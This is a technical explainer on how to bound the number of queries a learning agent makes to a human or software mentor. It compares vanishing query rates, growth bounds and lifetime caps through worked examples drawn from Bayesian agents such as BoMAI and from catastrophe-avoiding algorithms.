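# Vanishing query rate or bounded total queries: how to measure the burden an agent places on its mentor

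## The agent, the mentor and the ways of counting queries

A learning agent is a computer program that chooses actions one after another and improves its choices with experience. Some learning agents can ask a mentor, usually a person, to pick the next action when they are unsure what to do. Each request takes some of the mentor's time, so researchers try to prove that the requests stay few. Some proofs show that the share of steps spent asking falls towards zero. Others cap the number of requests, over the agent's whole life or within each task. The share can fall towards zero while the number of requests grows without limit, so a proof of the first kind does not imply a cap on the total.

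An agent that buys supplies for a company works in steps, such as opening a price list, drafting an offer and placing an order. Before any step, it can ask the purchasing manager, its mentor, to decide what happens next. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar case, in which a manager runs several agents that each handle one purchase. An agent may lack a detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, and the manager supplies it. In most of the theory, the mentor names an action instead. The mentor can also be software. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows either a human or a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that designers already know to be safe. Other papers call the mentor a demonstrator, advisor, expert or teacher.

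### Why the agent asks, and why it should ask less over time

Most learning algorithms find out what works by trying everything. This is harmless when the agent can make up for any error later, but Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that many errors, such as crashing a car, cannot be made up for. They give the example of a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. The agent has no evidence about which is which. If it avoids both, it may miss the high reward, and if it tries one, it may be stuck with the low reward. The purchasing agent faces such a choice when two unknown suppliers each offer an exclusive ten-year contract. A manager who knows the suppliers can tell the agent in one answer which contract to sign, so the agent doesn't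 have to risk signing the wrong one.

An agent that asked on every step would leave the manager doing all the buying. Plaut and colleagues therefore set two aims: the agent's performance should approach the mentor's, and the agent should become self-sufficient. Wang and colleagues add that one person often serves several agents. In one of their examples, a coding agent has stopped work to find out which time zone defines a business day, another has stopped to find out whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount, and both are waiting for the same person. Their model separately penalizes each interruption, each answer, and each period in which a task stays unfinished. They also mention that when few people are on duty at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, staff can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents pass cases to a human.

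### The basic quantities

A query is one step on which the agent asks the mentor instead of acting alone. The horizon, T, is the number of steps the agent runs, or the number its designers plan for. The query count, Q(T), is the number of queries in the first T steps, and the query rate is Q(T)/T. If the purchasing agent asks the manager 30 times in 1,000 steps, its count is 30 and its rate is 3%. When the agent's behaviour or surroundings are partly random, theorems often concern the expected count, which is the average over many hypothetical runs, though a single run can have more queries than that.

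The query probability, θ(t), is the chance that the agent queries at step t, given everything seen so far. Two copies of the purchasing agent that have met different suppliers can therefore have different query probabilities at the same step. Unlike the rate, which summarizes the past, θ(t) concerns a single step.

A quantity is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, meaning that it eventually stays below any fixed fraction of T, however small. For example, the square root of T is sublinear, but 1% of T is not. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the number of queries is sublinear exactly when the query rate tends to zero.

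Regret measures how much worse the agent does than a comparator, here usually the mentor. The 2025 definition by Plaut and colleagues compares two runs from the same starting point, one in which the mentor chooses every action and one in which the agent is in charge:

Regret(T) = (expected total reward of the mentor's run) − (expected total reward of the agent's run)

Reward is the score for each step. Suppose the purchasing agent signs the bad ten-year contract on its first day. In the mentor's imagined run, the good supplier stays in place, so the gap in total reward between the two runs grows with every later step. Some other definitions compare the agent with the mentor only in situations the agent has reached. Under those definitions, an agent stuck with the bad contract can still count as doing as well as possible, because it no longer has a better option. Neither kind of definition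 requires a perfect mentor, so an agent with low regret may still perform poorly if its mentor does.

An episode is one task, or one run between resets, where a reset returns the agent to a starting state. For the purchasing agent, an episode can be one purchase. Resets limit the harm an error can do, because the agent starts again after a ruined episode. Plaut and colleagues exclude resets, so their agent has a single long run and must continue from whatever state its actions lead to.

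The last term to define is "anytime". *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) calls an algorithm anytime if it does not need to know the horizon in advance. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) also requires a meaningful guarantee at every intermediate step. An anytime guarantee about queries therefore holds at every time step for a single agent that is not tuned to a known horizon.

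Many proofs establish less than this. Suppose designers tell the purchasing agent its horizon T and have it query at random with probability 1/√T on every step. A version built for 10,000 steps queries on about 1% of them, and a version built for a million queries on about 0.1%. The rate tends to zero across versions as T grows, but each version's probability of querying stays the same throughout its run.

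### Four promises about queries

A vanishing-rate guarantee is a proof that the query rate or the query probability tends to zero. Under such a guarantee, the agent can still make infinitely many queries. For example, if the purchasing agent queries only on steps that are perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), it makes about √T queries by step T. That is 100 queries in its first 10,000 steps, a rate of 1%, and 1,000 in its first million, a rate of 0.1%.

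A query rate can also tend to zero too slowly to be useful. If an agent makes T/ln(ln T) queries in T steps, where ln is the natural logarithm, its query rate tends to zero but is still about 45% after ten thousand steps and about 30% after a trillion.

If the query probability tends to zero, so does the average query rate. For any positive level, say 1%, the query probability stays below that level from some step N onwards. The steps before N can hold at most N queries, which become a negligible share of T as T grows, and the later steps add fewer than one query per hundred steps on average. The converse is false, because the agent that asks at the perfect squares has a query rate that tends to zero even though its query probability returns to 1 at every square. Cohen and Hutter proved the stronger property, a query probability that tends to zero, for an agent that plans for the worst case,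 but they gave no finite bound that would locate N.

The total number of queries depends on how fast the query probability θ(t) falls. If θ(t) is 1/t and each decision is an independent draw, the expected count grows like ln T and the queries never end. If θ(t) is 1/t², the agent makes fewer than two queries on average over its lifetime. *EAPO* (2025) describes a method for training a model that can call an expert. It includes a 1/t schedule, in which the model gets to use an expert's reply with probability 1/s at training step s. With one call at every step, the model would use about 14 replies in the first million steps, but the expert would still have answered a million queries, because the draw takes place after the reply comes back.

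A growth bound is a proven limit on how fast the number of queries grows, stated as a function of T such as ln T or √T. If that function is sublinear, the query rate also vanishes. If the proof includes the constants, the bound also limits the number of queries in a finite run. Many proofs omit them. A bound written O(√T) means that the number of queries is at most some fixed multiple of √T once T is large enough, and that multiple could be 2 or 2,000.

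A bounded-total guarantee is a proof that lifetime queries stay below a number that does not depend on T. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) contains a theorem of this type, for a learner that makes at most r calls to a teacher and then solves its tasks without the teacher. The bound does not determine when the queries occur. With a lifetime bound of 500, the purchasing agent could use all its queries on the first 500 steps of one long negotiation.

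İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021) set a cap of this kind in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on three Atari video games with a cap of 10,000 queries, about 0.3% of the 3 million training steps. The agents asked on every step until they reached the cap. A full-length episode lasts 27,000 steps, so an agent can use all its queries within a single game, in about eleven minutes of play at normal speed. The mentor was another trained program and could easily answer 15 queries a second.

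The usual method for making an algorithm anytime can also break a lifetime cap on queries. In the doubling trick, the agent runs as if its horizon were, say, 1,000 steps, then starts again from scratch with a horizon of 2,000, then 4,000, and so on. Besson and Kaufmann proved that this multiplies a regret bound of order √T by only a constant factor of about 3.4, but turns a bound of order log T into one of order (log T)². Queries also add up across runs. If each run has its own cap of 500, an agent that starts with 1,000 steps needs 30 runs to get past a trillion, and its total can reach 15,000. Sarkar and Sinha also object that every restart discards the data from earlier runs.

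A per-episode cap limits the queries within one episode, but it does not make the query rate vanish or bound the total. If each episode is a purchase that takes 100 steps and the cap is 2, the agent can ask on 2% of its steps forever, which is up to 20,000 queries in a million steps. A vanishing rate does not guarantee that the agent stays within a per-episode cap either. The agent that asks at the perfect squares makes ten queries in its first 100 steps and exceeds the cap of 2 in each of its first four purchases.

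An average per episode is weaker still. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the average number of requests per episode as a share of a nominal budget, about 13% for its own method. Even with an average that low, a few episodes could use far more.

### How the counts grow

The table gives the number of queries after T steps for six patterns of growth, with every constant factor set to 1. At one step per second, 10^4 steps take just under three hours, 10^6 take 12 days, 10^9 take 32 years and 10^12 take about 32,000 years.

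| Query count | T = 10^4 | T = 10^6 | T = 10^9 | T = 10^12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed cap of 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| ln T | 9 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| √T | 100 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000,000 |
| T^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| T^(5/6) | 2,154 | 100,000 | 31,622,777 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 1% of T | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

In four of the six rows, from ln T to T^(5/6), the rate tends to zero while the count grows without limit. After 10^12 steps, ln T is about 28, √T is a million and T^(5/6) is ten billion. Apart from logarithmic and constant factors, T^(5/6) is the query bound that Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 for one-dimensional inputs. An agent that asks on 1% of its steps would also have made ten billion queries by then, and fewer than T^(5/6) at every earlier point.

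A count of ln T has no ceiling, but it passes the fixed cap of 500 only after about 10^217 steps. The constant factor matters a great deal, because a count of 100 ln T passes 500 before step 150 and reaches about 2,760 by step 10^12.

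## Proofs that the chance of a query falls to zero

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, with various co-authors, have designed three Bayesian agents whose query probability provably tends to zero. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each a prior weight, the probability it assigns to the hypothesis before seeing any evidence. As evidence arrives, the agent moves weight towards the hypotheses that predicted that evidence best. World-models are hypotheses about what the agent will observe after each action, and mentor-models are hypotheses about which action the mentor would choose. The lists can be infinitely long and could include every computer program that makes such predictions.

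The agents learn about the mentor's choices only from queries, so an agent that stopped asking too early could stay wrong forever. The three query rules address this problem differently, and their theorems differ in strength. All the theorems assume that the true hypothesis is on the list.

### Asking in proportion to what the agent expects to learn

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent named BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs in a sealed room and maximizes only the current episode's reward, a design that aims to remove any incentive to gain power outside the room. BoMAI's mentor takes over for whole episodes. At the start of episode i, BoMAI calculates its expected information gain, which measures how far its weights would move, on average, if the mentor chose every action in that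 episode. The mentor then takes over with probability

p(i) = min(1, η × expected information gain),

where η is a positive constant that the designers pick. In all other episodes, BoMAI follows the plan that earns the most reward according to its single most probable world-model.

Suppose η = 1, only two mentor-models remain, and one episode with the mentor in charge would show which is right. If the models have equal weight, the expected information gain is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the mentor takes over with probability 69%. If the weights are 99% and 1%, the gain is about 0.056 and the probability falls to 5.6%.

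The theorem is that the squares of these probabilities, p(1)² + p(2)² + …, have a finite expected sum. The proof gives an explicit limit for it:

η × H / (w₁ × w₂).

Here H is the entropy of the prior weights, a measure of how uncertain BoMAI is at the start, and w₁ and w₂ are the prior weights of the true mentor-model and the true world-model.

The mentor takes over episode i with probability p(i), and the information gained from a takeover is at least p(i)/η, so BoMAI gains at least p(i)²/η on average in that episode. The total gain cannot exceed H, because BoMAI cannot learn more than it was uncertain about. These averages are taken over all the hypotheses in proportion to their weights. The real world is only one of those hypotheses, so the proof divides by w₁ × w₂ to get a limit for it.

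That division makes the limit large. With 1,000 equally likely mentor-models, 1,000 equally likely world-models and η = 1, H is about 13.8 and the limit is about 13.8 million. A squared probability is at most 1, so in this case the theorem does not restrict how often BoMAI queries its mentor during the first 13.8 million or so episodes.

### Asking when the mentor might do much better

Cohen and Hutter's agent plans for the worst case. It collects its most probable world-models until they account for a chosen share of the total weight, say 95%, and looks for the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. That reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is Y. The agent then draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the reward X that this mentor would earn in this world. It also draws a positive random number Z, for example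 from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2. It queries the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0.

If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5, the agent asks when Z falls below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. The agent always asks when Y = 0. In that case, every available plan might earn nothing from then on under some model in the collection, so the agent has no plan it can rely on.

To prove that θ(t) tends to 0 with probability 1, Cohen and Hutter first show that the agent's own plan eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would under any pair of models that keeps some weight. The gap between X and Y then shrinks to zero or below for nearly every pair the agent might draw, so a positive Z is rarely smaller than the gap. Y equals 0 only finitely often, because they assume that real rewards stay above some positive minimum.

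Cohen and Hutter write that they would have preferred finite bounds to a limit alone, but knew of no finite performance bound for any agent in environments this general, except for bounds on the error in predicting the results of the agent's own policy. They say regret bounds are impossible in such environments because of traps, mistakes that the agent can never undo. They cite a regret bound by Vanessa Kosoy that relies on the stronger assumptions that the agent has an expert mentor and only finitely many models.

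### Asking when the likely mentor-models disagree

Two years later, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, obtained a finite bound for an easier task. Their agent, the imitator, tries only to act as the mentor would and does not pursue reward. It ranks the mentor-models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries with the probability left over.

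Suppose the purchasing agent from the previous section works this way and has kept two models of its manager. For a given offer, one model assigns a 70% probability to the manager accepting and 30% to haggling. The other assigns 50% to each. The agent accepts with probability 50%, haggles with probability 30%, and asks the manager with the remaining 20%. If the models agreed exactly, it would not ask.

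The theorem limits the expected sum of the cubes:

E[θ(0)³ + θ(1)³ + θ(2)³ + …] ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

A is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the true mentor-model. The proof starts from a bound on the squared disagreement among the kept models, but that bound covers only the steps on which the imitator sees the mentor's choice. The imitator sees that choice at step t with probability θ(t), which adds a third factor of θ(t) and turns the squares into cubes.

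A smaller α makes the imitator more faithful but worsens the bound. The chance that the imitator ever discards the true model is at most α/w, so α has to be well below w. The bound then grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and do not know whether it can be improved. They acknowledge that in many settings no model on the list will match the real mentor exactly, and leave that case to future work.

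### From probabilities to a number of queries

The expected query count is the expected sum of the query probabilities, so a bound on the sum of their squares or cubes has to be converted into a bound on the sum of the probabilities. The average of the squares of some numbers is never less than the square of their average. If the squares of T probabilities add up to at most C, their average square is at most C/T, so the average probability is at most √(C/T) and the sum is at most √(C × T). The same reasoning with cubes gives a sum of at most C^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Both are cases of Hölder's inequality, and Cohen and colleagues (2022) do the cube calculation as a step towards another result.

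For BoMAI, the squared probabilities are summed over episodes rather than steps, so the expected number of episodes with the mentor in charge is at most √(C × n) after n episodes. The agent queries the mentor at every step of these episodes. If each episode has m steps, the expected number of queries after T steps is at most √(m × C × T). This bound still grows in proportion to √T, but it is larger for longer episodes.

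Neither theorem alone implies a smaller power of T. If θ(t) = t^(−0.51), the squares of the probabilities have a finite sum, but the count grows like T^0.49. If θ(t) = t^(−0.34), the cubes have a finite sum, but the count grows like T^0.66. For Cohen and Hutter's worst-case planner, θ(t) tends to 0 at no stated speed, which implies only that the count is sublinear.

The table compares four schedules for θ(t), each with independent draws. The last column gives the median number of steps from step 10^6 to the next query.

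| θ(t) | Sum of squares | Sum of cubes | Expected queries by 10^6 | Expected queries by 10^12 | Median wait after 10^6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/ln t (from t = 3) | infinite | infinite | 78,600 | 38 billion | 10 steps |
| 1/(2√t) | infinite | 0.33 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,400 steps |
| 1/t | 1.64 | 1.20 | 14 | 28 | 1,000,000 steps |
| 1/t² | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.6 | 1.6 | usually no further query |

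All four schedules satisfy the 2020 theorem. The schedule 1/ln t satisfies neither of the other theorems, and 1/(2√t) has a finite sum of cubes but not of squares. A mentor who knew only that the query probability tends to zero could therefore expect anything from two queries to 38 billion over a trillion steps, or more if the probability falls more slowly.

### Whether the queries ever stop

The conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, implies that with probability 1 the agent makes infinitely many queries if the sum θ(1) + θ(2) + … is infinite in its run, and only finitely many if the sum is finite. The lemma allows θ(t) to depend on everything that has happened so far, so it applies to all three agents.

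An agent can query its mentor forever even if the squares or cubes of its query probabilities have a finite sum. For example, the squares of 1/t and 1/t² both have finite sums, but queries stop for good only under 1/t². Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that their bound allows infinitely many queries.

The schedule 1/t shows how long the silences can be. The chance that the agent makes no query from step T + 1 to step n is

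(1 − 1/(T+1)) × (1 − 1/(T+2)) × … × (1 − 1/n) = T/n,

because each factor equals (s − 1)/s for its step s, and everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. This chance is one half when n = 2T, so the median wait after step T is about T more steps. After 32 years at one step per second, there is an even chance of another query within the next 32 years, and a 10% chance that none comes in the next 288. A query is nevertheless certain to come eventually. Under 1/t², by contrast, the chance of any further query after step T is 1/(T + 1), or about one in a million after a million steps.

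An agent that is certain to stop querying eventually may still have no cap on its total queries. If the chance of a query at step t is 1/t², no single number limits the queries in every run. A run with 500 queries is extremely unlikely but possible.

### Rare spikes late in life

Cohen and colleagues (2019) remark that their theorem essentially makes p(i), the probability that the mentor takes over from BoMAI in episode i, o(1/√i) with probability 1, which means that p(i) becomes negligible compared with 1/√i as i grows. A finite sum of squared probabilities does not guarantee this. Suppose the mentor takes over with probability 1/k in episode 2^k (episodes 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) and never in other episodes. The squares add up to about 1.64, but in episode 2^20 (1,048,576) the takeover probability is 5%, about 50 times 1/√i, and the ratio keeps growing at later powers of 2. The takeovers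 also never end, because the probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have an infinite sum.

The remark does hold for the running average of p(i). For any small number ε, the squares after some episode add up to less than ε, so those later episodes contribute at most √(ε × n) expected takeovers by episode n. The remark would also hold for p(i) itself if that probability never rose, but BoMAI's can rise, for example when it reaches a situation in which its remaining hypotheses make different predictions. The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), applies the remark to the expected value of p(i) instead. The same counterexample applies to that version, because its probabilities are fixed in advance and so equal their expected values.

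It is unknown whether BoMAI would produce spikes like these, but the theorem allows them. A mentor therefore could not infer from a low average that the next episode was safe to miss.

### 487 queries against a bound of 10^50

Cohen and colleagues (2022) also tested the imitator on a small simulated problem. The mentor works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three clients. For each recommendation, she says yes or no to four features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and a photogenic look. For each client and feature, she says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These 12 probabilities give the imitator 3^12 = 531,441 possible mentor-models. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the correct set.

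In 20 runs of 32,768 steps with α = 10^-14, the imitator queried on about 1.5% of steps (487 ± 53 queries per run), and no client quit. But only three steps in eight call for a recommendation. On the others, every model predicts that the mentor does nothing, so the imitator never queries. It queried on about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps per run that called for a recommendation.

The theorem gives a very different figure. There are 17 possible actions, 16 combinations of answers plus doing nothing. If all models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubes is

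17 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) × 10^42 ≈ 2 × 10^50.

The cubes of T probabilities can never sum to more than T, so the bound rules nothing out until the imitator has run for more than 2 × 10^50 steps. For 32,768 steps, it converts to a limit of 6 × 10^19 queries.

Much of the bound's size comes from the tiny α, but the bound remains too large to be useful even with a larger one. The imitator is guaranteed to keep the true model only if α is below w, here about 2 × 10^-6, and even at that value the bound is about 3 × 10^25. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the mentor choose every action for a while at the start, so that the true model gains weight before the analysis begins. If it reached a weight of one half and the designers then set α to 10^-3, the bound would fall to about 10^12. At one step per second, that is still 32,000 years, so an explicit bound can be as uninformative in practice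 as a proof that gives only the limit.

A rough calculation for this example comes much closer to the observed count. Suppose the mentor says yes to some feature with probability 2/3, and the main rival hypothesis puts that probability at 1/3. Each yes doubles the odds in favour of the truth and each no halves them, so the odds double once every three queries on average. The imitator drops the rival when the odds reach about 10^14 to 1, which takes 47 net doublings, or about 140 queries. Each query about a client reveals all four answers, and queries about that client continue until the last feature is settled. Three clients should therefore need somewhat more than 420 queries, which is consistent with the 487 observed.

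Queries also stop permanently in this example, because the leftover probability is 0 once a single model remains, and the weights never change without queries. The count of 487 is therefore probably close to the imitator's lifetime total. If the designers changed α from 10^-14 to 10^-28, the imitator would need roughly twice as many queries, while the proved bound would grow by a factor of 10^42. These results depend on a short list of models that are easy to tell apart. The theorem also covers infinite lists, where new disagreements can keep appearing.

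### Dismissing the mentor

Cohen and colleagues (2019) draw two practical conclusions from BoMAI's falling takeover probability. In principle, many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor. More realistically, they argue, people can dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied with BoMAI's performance. This gives up any guarantee of further improvement, but people no longer need one at that point. They also expect BoMAI to eventually outperform people by a wide margin, which would make keeping a mentor a small burden by comparison.

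It is hard to know when BoMAI performs well enough. It provably comes to earn at least as much reward as the mentor would, to within any margin, but the theorem does not establish when. A low probability that the mentor takes over is not a reliable sign either. It means that BoMAI expects to learn little from the mentor, but the authors note that BoMAI cannot calculate from this how large its prediction errors might still be. The people in charge would have to judge by past results, which cover only situations that have already come up.

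Dismissing the mentor also gives up the guarantee that BoMAI will catch up with the mentor, as well as any further improvement. The proof of that guarantee depends on the mentor being able to take over again. If BoMAI kept mispredicting what would happen under the mentor's policy, its expected information gain would stay high and the mentor would keep taking over. Without a mentor, nothing in the proof corrects such errors. If the purchasing agent met its first ten-year contract after the manager had left, no theorem would guarantee that it chose as well as the manager.

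BoMAI can at least act without a mentor, because it always has a plan. The other two agents would need new rules, because Cohen and Hutter's planner defers to the mentor whenever all its plans have a worst-case reward of zero, and the imitator has no action assigned to its leftover probability. Both agents' safety theorems assume that the mentor chooses the action on those steps, however rare they become.

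## Proofs that queries grow more slowly than the running time

Plaut and colleagues directly bound the expected number of queries as a power of the horizon T. They avoid the Bayesian calculations that Cohen and Hutter's agents rely on, because these become intractable in complex environments. Their agent measures how far a new situation lies from those it has already asked about. Its only aim in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* is to avoid disaster, while *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* also requires it to earn reward. Both papers prove that the query rate tends to zero, but only across agents built for longer and longer horizons.

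### Payoffs as chances of avoiding catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, the agent receives an input on each step, which is a list of n numbers that describes its situation. A purchasing agent that judges offers by price alone has n = 1, and one that also considers delivery time has n = 2. The agent either acts or queries the mentor, who names an action. The payoff is the probability that no catastrophe happens on that step, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the probability that the agent gets through the whole run without a catastrophe. If every payoff is 0.999, the agent has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

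The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's answers. Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's chance of getting through the run without a catastrophe minus the logarithm of the agent's. If the mentor's chance is 99% and the regret is 0.01, the agent's chance is about 98%. Plaut and colleagues also prove a bound for a simpler measure, the sum of the extra risks the agent takes on each step. The calculations below use that sum.

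To apply an answer to a new input, the agent needs some link between the two. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization: for any inputs x and x′, taking the mentor's action for x′ when the input is x changes the payoff by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. Their example is an X-ray: if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot, a 3.1 mm spot is probably safe to ignore too. If the manager accepted an offer at €40, accepting a similar one at €41 adds at most L × 1 to the risk. The assumption can fail if the description leaves out something important, such as a legal limit at €40.50. A better description would place the two offers far apart. The agent does not need to know L or the description itself, but it must be able to measure the distance from a new input to the nearest one it has stored.

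The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues allow two versions of this condition. The first lets an opponent choose the inputs but requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when the learner sees the right answer after every step. The second requires only a finite VC dimension, but the inputs must be partly random. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of actions. Rules of the form "accept any offer below a certain price" have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent can keep naming prices in the gap where the remaining rules disagree. Plaut and colleagues also prove that without some condition on the class, an agent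 with a vanishing query rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

### Random queries and unfamiliar inputs

The agent begins with a finite list of policies that approximates the class, all with equal weight. On each step, it draws one policy in proportion to the weights and considers the action that policy proposes. It then queries the mentor in two cases:

- With a fixed probability p, it queries whatever the input is, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor's answer.
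- It queries if the input is unfamiliar, meaning that no stored input for which the mentor chose the proposed action lies within a distance r. It then stores the new input with the mentor's answer.

On all other steps, the agent takes the proposed action.

The random queries limit the agent's mistakes, meaning actions that differ from the mentor's. The expected number of mistakes is at most of order 1/p², a bound that Plaut and colleagues take from work by Russo and colleagues on learning from limited queries. The distance check limits the harm of each mistake. The agent acts alone only if the mentor has chosen the same action for an input within distance r, so the extra risk is at most L × r.

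Suppose n = 1, L = 1 and T = 10^12. The paper's settings are then p = 1% and r = 10^-8. If we leave out constants and logarithms, as all the estimates below do, the agent makes at most about 10,000 mistakes, each adding at most 10^-8 to the risk. The total extra risk over a trillion steps is therefore at most about one in 10,000.

If the agent used only random queries, any of the 10,000 mistakes could be fatal. The distance check alone would allow a mistake at every one of the trillion steps, so keeping the total risk at one in 10,000 would require r = 10^-16. If the inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, nearly all of them would be unfamiliar at that threshold.

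### Ten billion queries to reach a rate of 1%

For general n, the settings are p = T^(−1/(4n+2)) and r = T^(−2/(2n+1)). The queries come from three sources:

- Random queries number p × T on average, which is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).
- Unfamiliar inputs for which the proposed action was right account for at most about T^(2n/(2n+1)) queries. Those with the same answer must lie more than r apart, and only a limited number of such points fit into a given region.
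- Unfamiliar inputs for which the proposed action was wrong cannot outnumber the mistakes, which are of order T^(1/(2n+1)).

The random queries form the largest group, so the expected number of queries is of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)),

while the total regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), which tends to zero as T grows.

For n = 1, the query bound is T^(5/6). At this bound, the query rate falls to 1% at T = 10^12, after ten billion queries, of which at most about 100 million come from unfamiliar inputs. For n = 10, the bound is T^(41/42), and the rate falls to 1% at T = 10^84, after 10^82 queries. At one step per second, a run lasting the age of the universe would have fewer than 10^18 steps. If the query count were √T, the rate would fall to 1% within 10,000 steps.

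The omitted factors can make these figures worse. One is the width of the region containing the inputs, raised to the power n, so in ten dimensions, doubling the width multiplies the bound on queries about unfamiliar inputs by about 1,000. Plaut and colleagues point out that their agent can handle an unbounded input space, because the number of queries scales with this factor. But if the region keeps widening as the agent runs, the factor can grow fast enough that the bound is no longer sublinear. For n = 1, this happens if the width grows faster than the cube root of T.

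### Why one agent's random queries do not thin out

Plaut and colleagues describe the agent as "gradually becoming self-sufficient" in their summary of *Avoiding Catastrophe* for general readers. The formal definition requires the query rate to tend to zero as the horizon T grows, but an agent's rate of random queries does not fall as it learns, because the algorithm receives T as an input and sets p before the first step. With n = 1, an agent built for a million steps has p = 10%, so it makes about ten random queries in its first hundred steps and about ten in its last hundred.

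Queries about unfamiliar inputs become rarer during a run if the inputs stay within a fixed region, but this can take a long time. In an easy case, n = 1, T = 10^12, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the mentor always gives the same answer, which the agent always proposes. A standard formula for random packing gives the share of inputs that are still unfamiliar. At one step per second, this share is more than half after a year and takes about 18 years to fall to 1%. The agent makes about 75 million of these queries in total, most of them in the first few years, while the ten billion random queries are spread evenly over the full 32,000 years.

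An agent built for a longer horizon therefore makes random queries less often, but it demands more of its mentor at the start because its threshold r is smaller. An agent built for a million steps uses a threshold of about 10^-4 and would make only about 7,500 queries on unfamiliar inputs in the same easy case.

### Restarting with doubled horizons

Plaut and colleagues note that the doubling trick turns their algorithm into an anytime one. If the first horizon is 1,000 steps and each restart doubles it, the random query probability for n = 1 starts at 32% and falls by about 11% at each restart. It reaches 1% after 30 restarts, when the agent has completed about a trillion steps. The query rate therefore falls within a single life. The total number of queries is at most about 2.3 times the number in the latest stage, so it still grows like T^(5/6). In ten dimensions, the probability falls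 by 1.6% per restart, so halving it takes 42 restarts.

The regret bound does not survive in the same form. If each stage has a total regret of at most H^(−1/3), where H is its horizon, the stages contribute

0.1 + 0.079 + 0.063 + 0.05 + … ≈ 0.48.

The sum converges to about 4.8 times the first stage's contribution. Later stages are much safer, but the agent has already taken the risks of the early ones. Lengthening the first stage from 1,000 steps to a million lowers the limit from 0.48 to about 0.05, but no length makes it zero.

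No other way of making the algorithm anytime could restore a total regret that tends to zero. If the mentor always picks the safest action, every step adds zero or more to the agent's regret, so the total can never fall as the agent runs. Plaut and colleagues explain in *Safe Learning* that their total regret tends to zero as a function of the horizon T, not of the time step t, and that this is possible because they set the parameters according to T. Designers can therefore choose a known horizon, with a total risk that shrinks as the horizon grows but random queries at a constant rate, or restarts, with a falling query rate but a fixed total risk. A known horizon suits a purchasing agent with a planned service life.

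### Agents whose actions change what comes next

*Avoiding Catastrophe* treats the inputs as given and compares the agent with the mentor on the inputs the agent receives. It also gives no credit for anything useful beyond staying safe. *Safe Learning* removes both restrictions. Its agent acts in a Markov decision process, an environment in which the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action. Some states may be impossible to leave. Regret is the gap in total reward between the mentor's own run and the agent's.

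In the version published in 2026, the bound on expected queries is of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

and the bound on regret has the same exponent, with an extra logarithm. The assumptions resemble the earlier ones. The mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class, though it need not be optimal, and the agent knows T and measures distances perfectly. Local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next state: if the agent takes the mentor's action for a nearby state, those probabilities change by at most L times the distance. The bounds are stated for two possible actions. With more actions, the agent runs one copy of the algorithm for each, and the bounds grow in proportion to the number of copies.

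The proof treats any departure from the mentor's course as a catastrophe that could lose the agent up to one unit of reward on every remaining step. If the total chance of departing is at most c, the agent loses at most about c × T. Plaut and colleagues make this precise by splitting regret into two parts, one for ending up in worse states than the mentor and one for choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. With n = 1 and T = 10^8, c is about 1%, so the agent loses at most about a million units of reward out of a possible hundred million.

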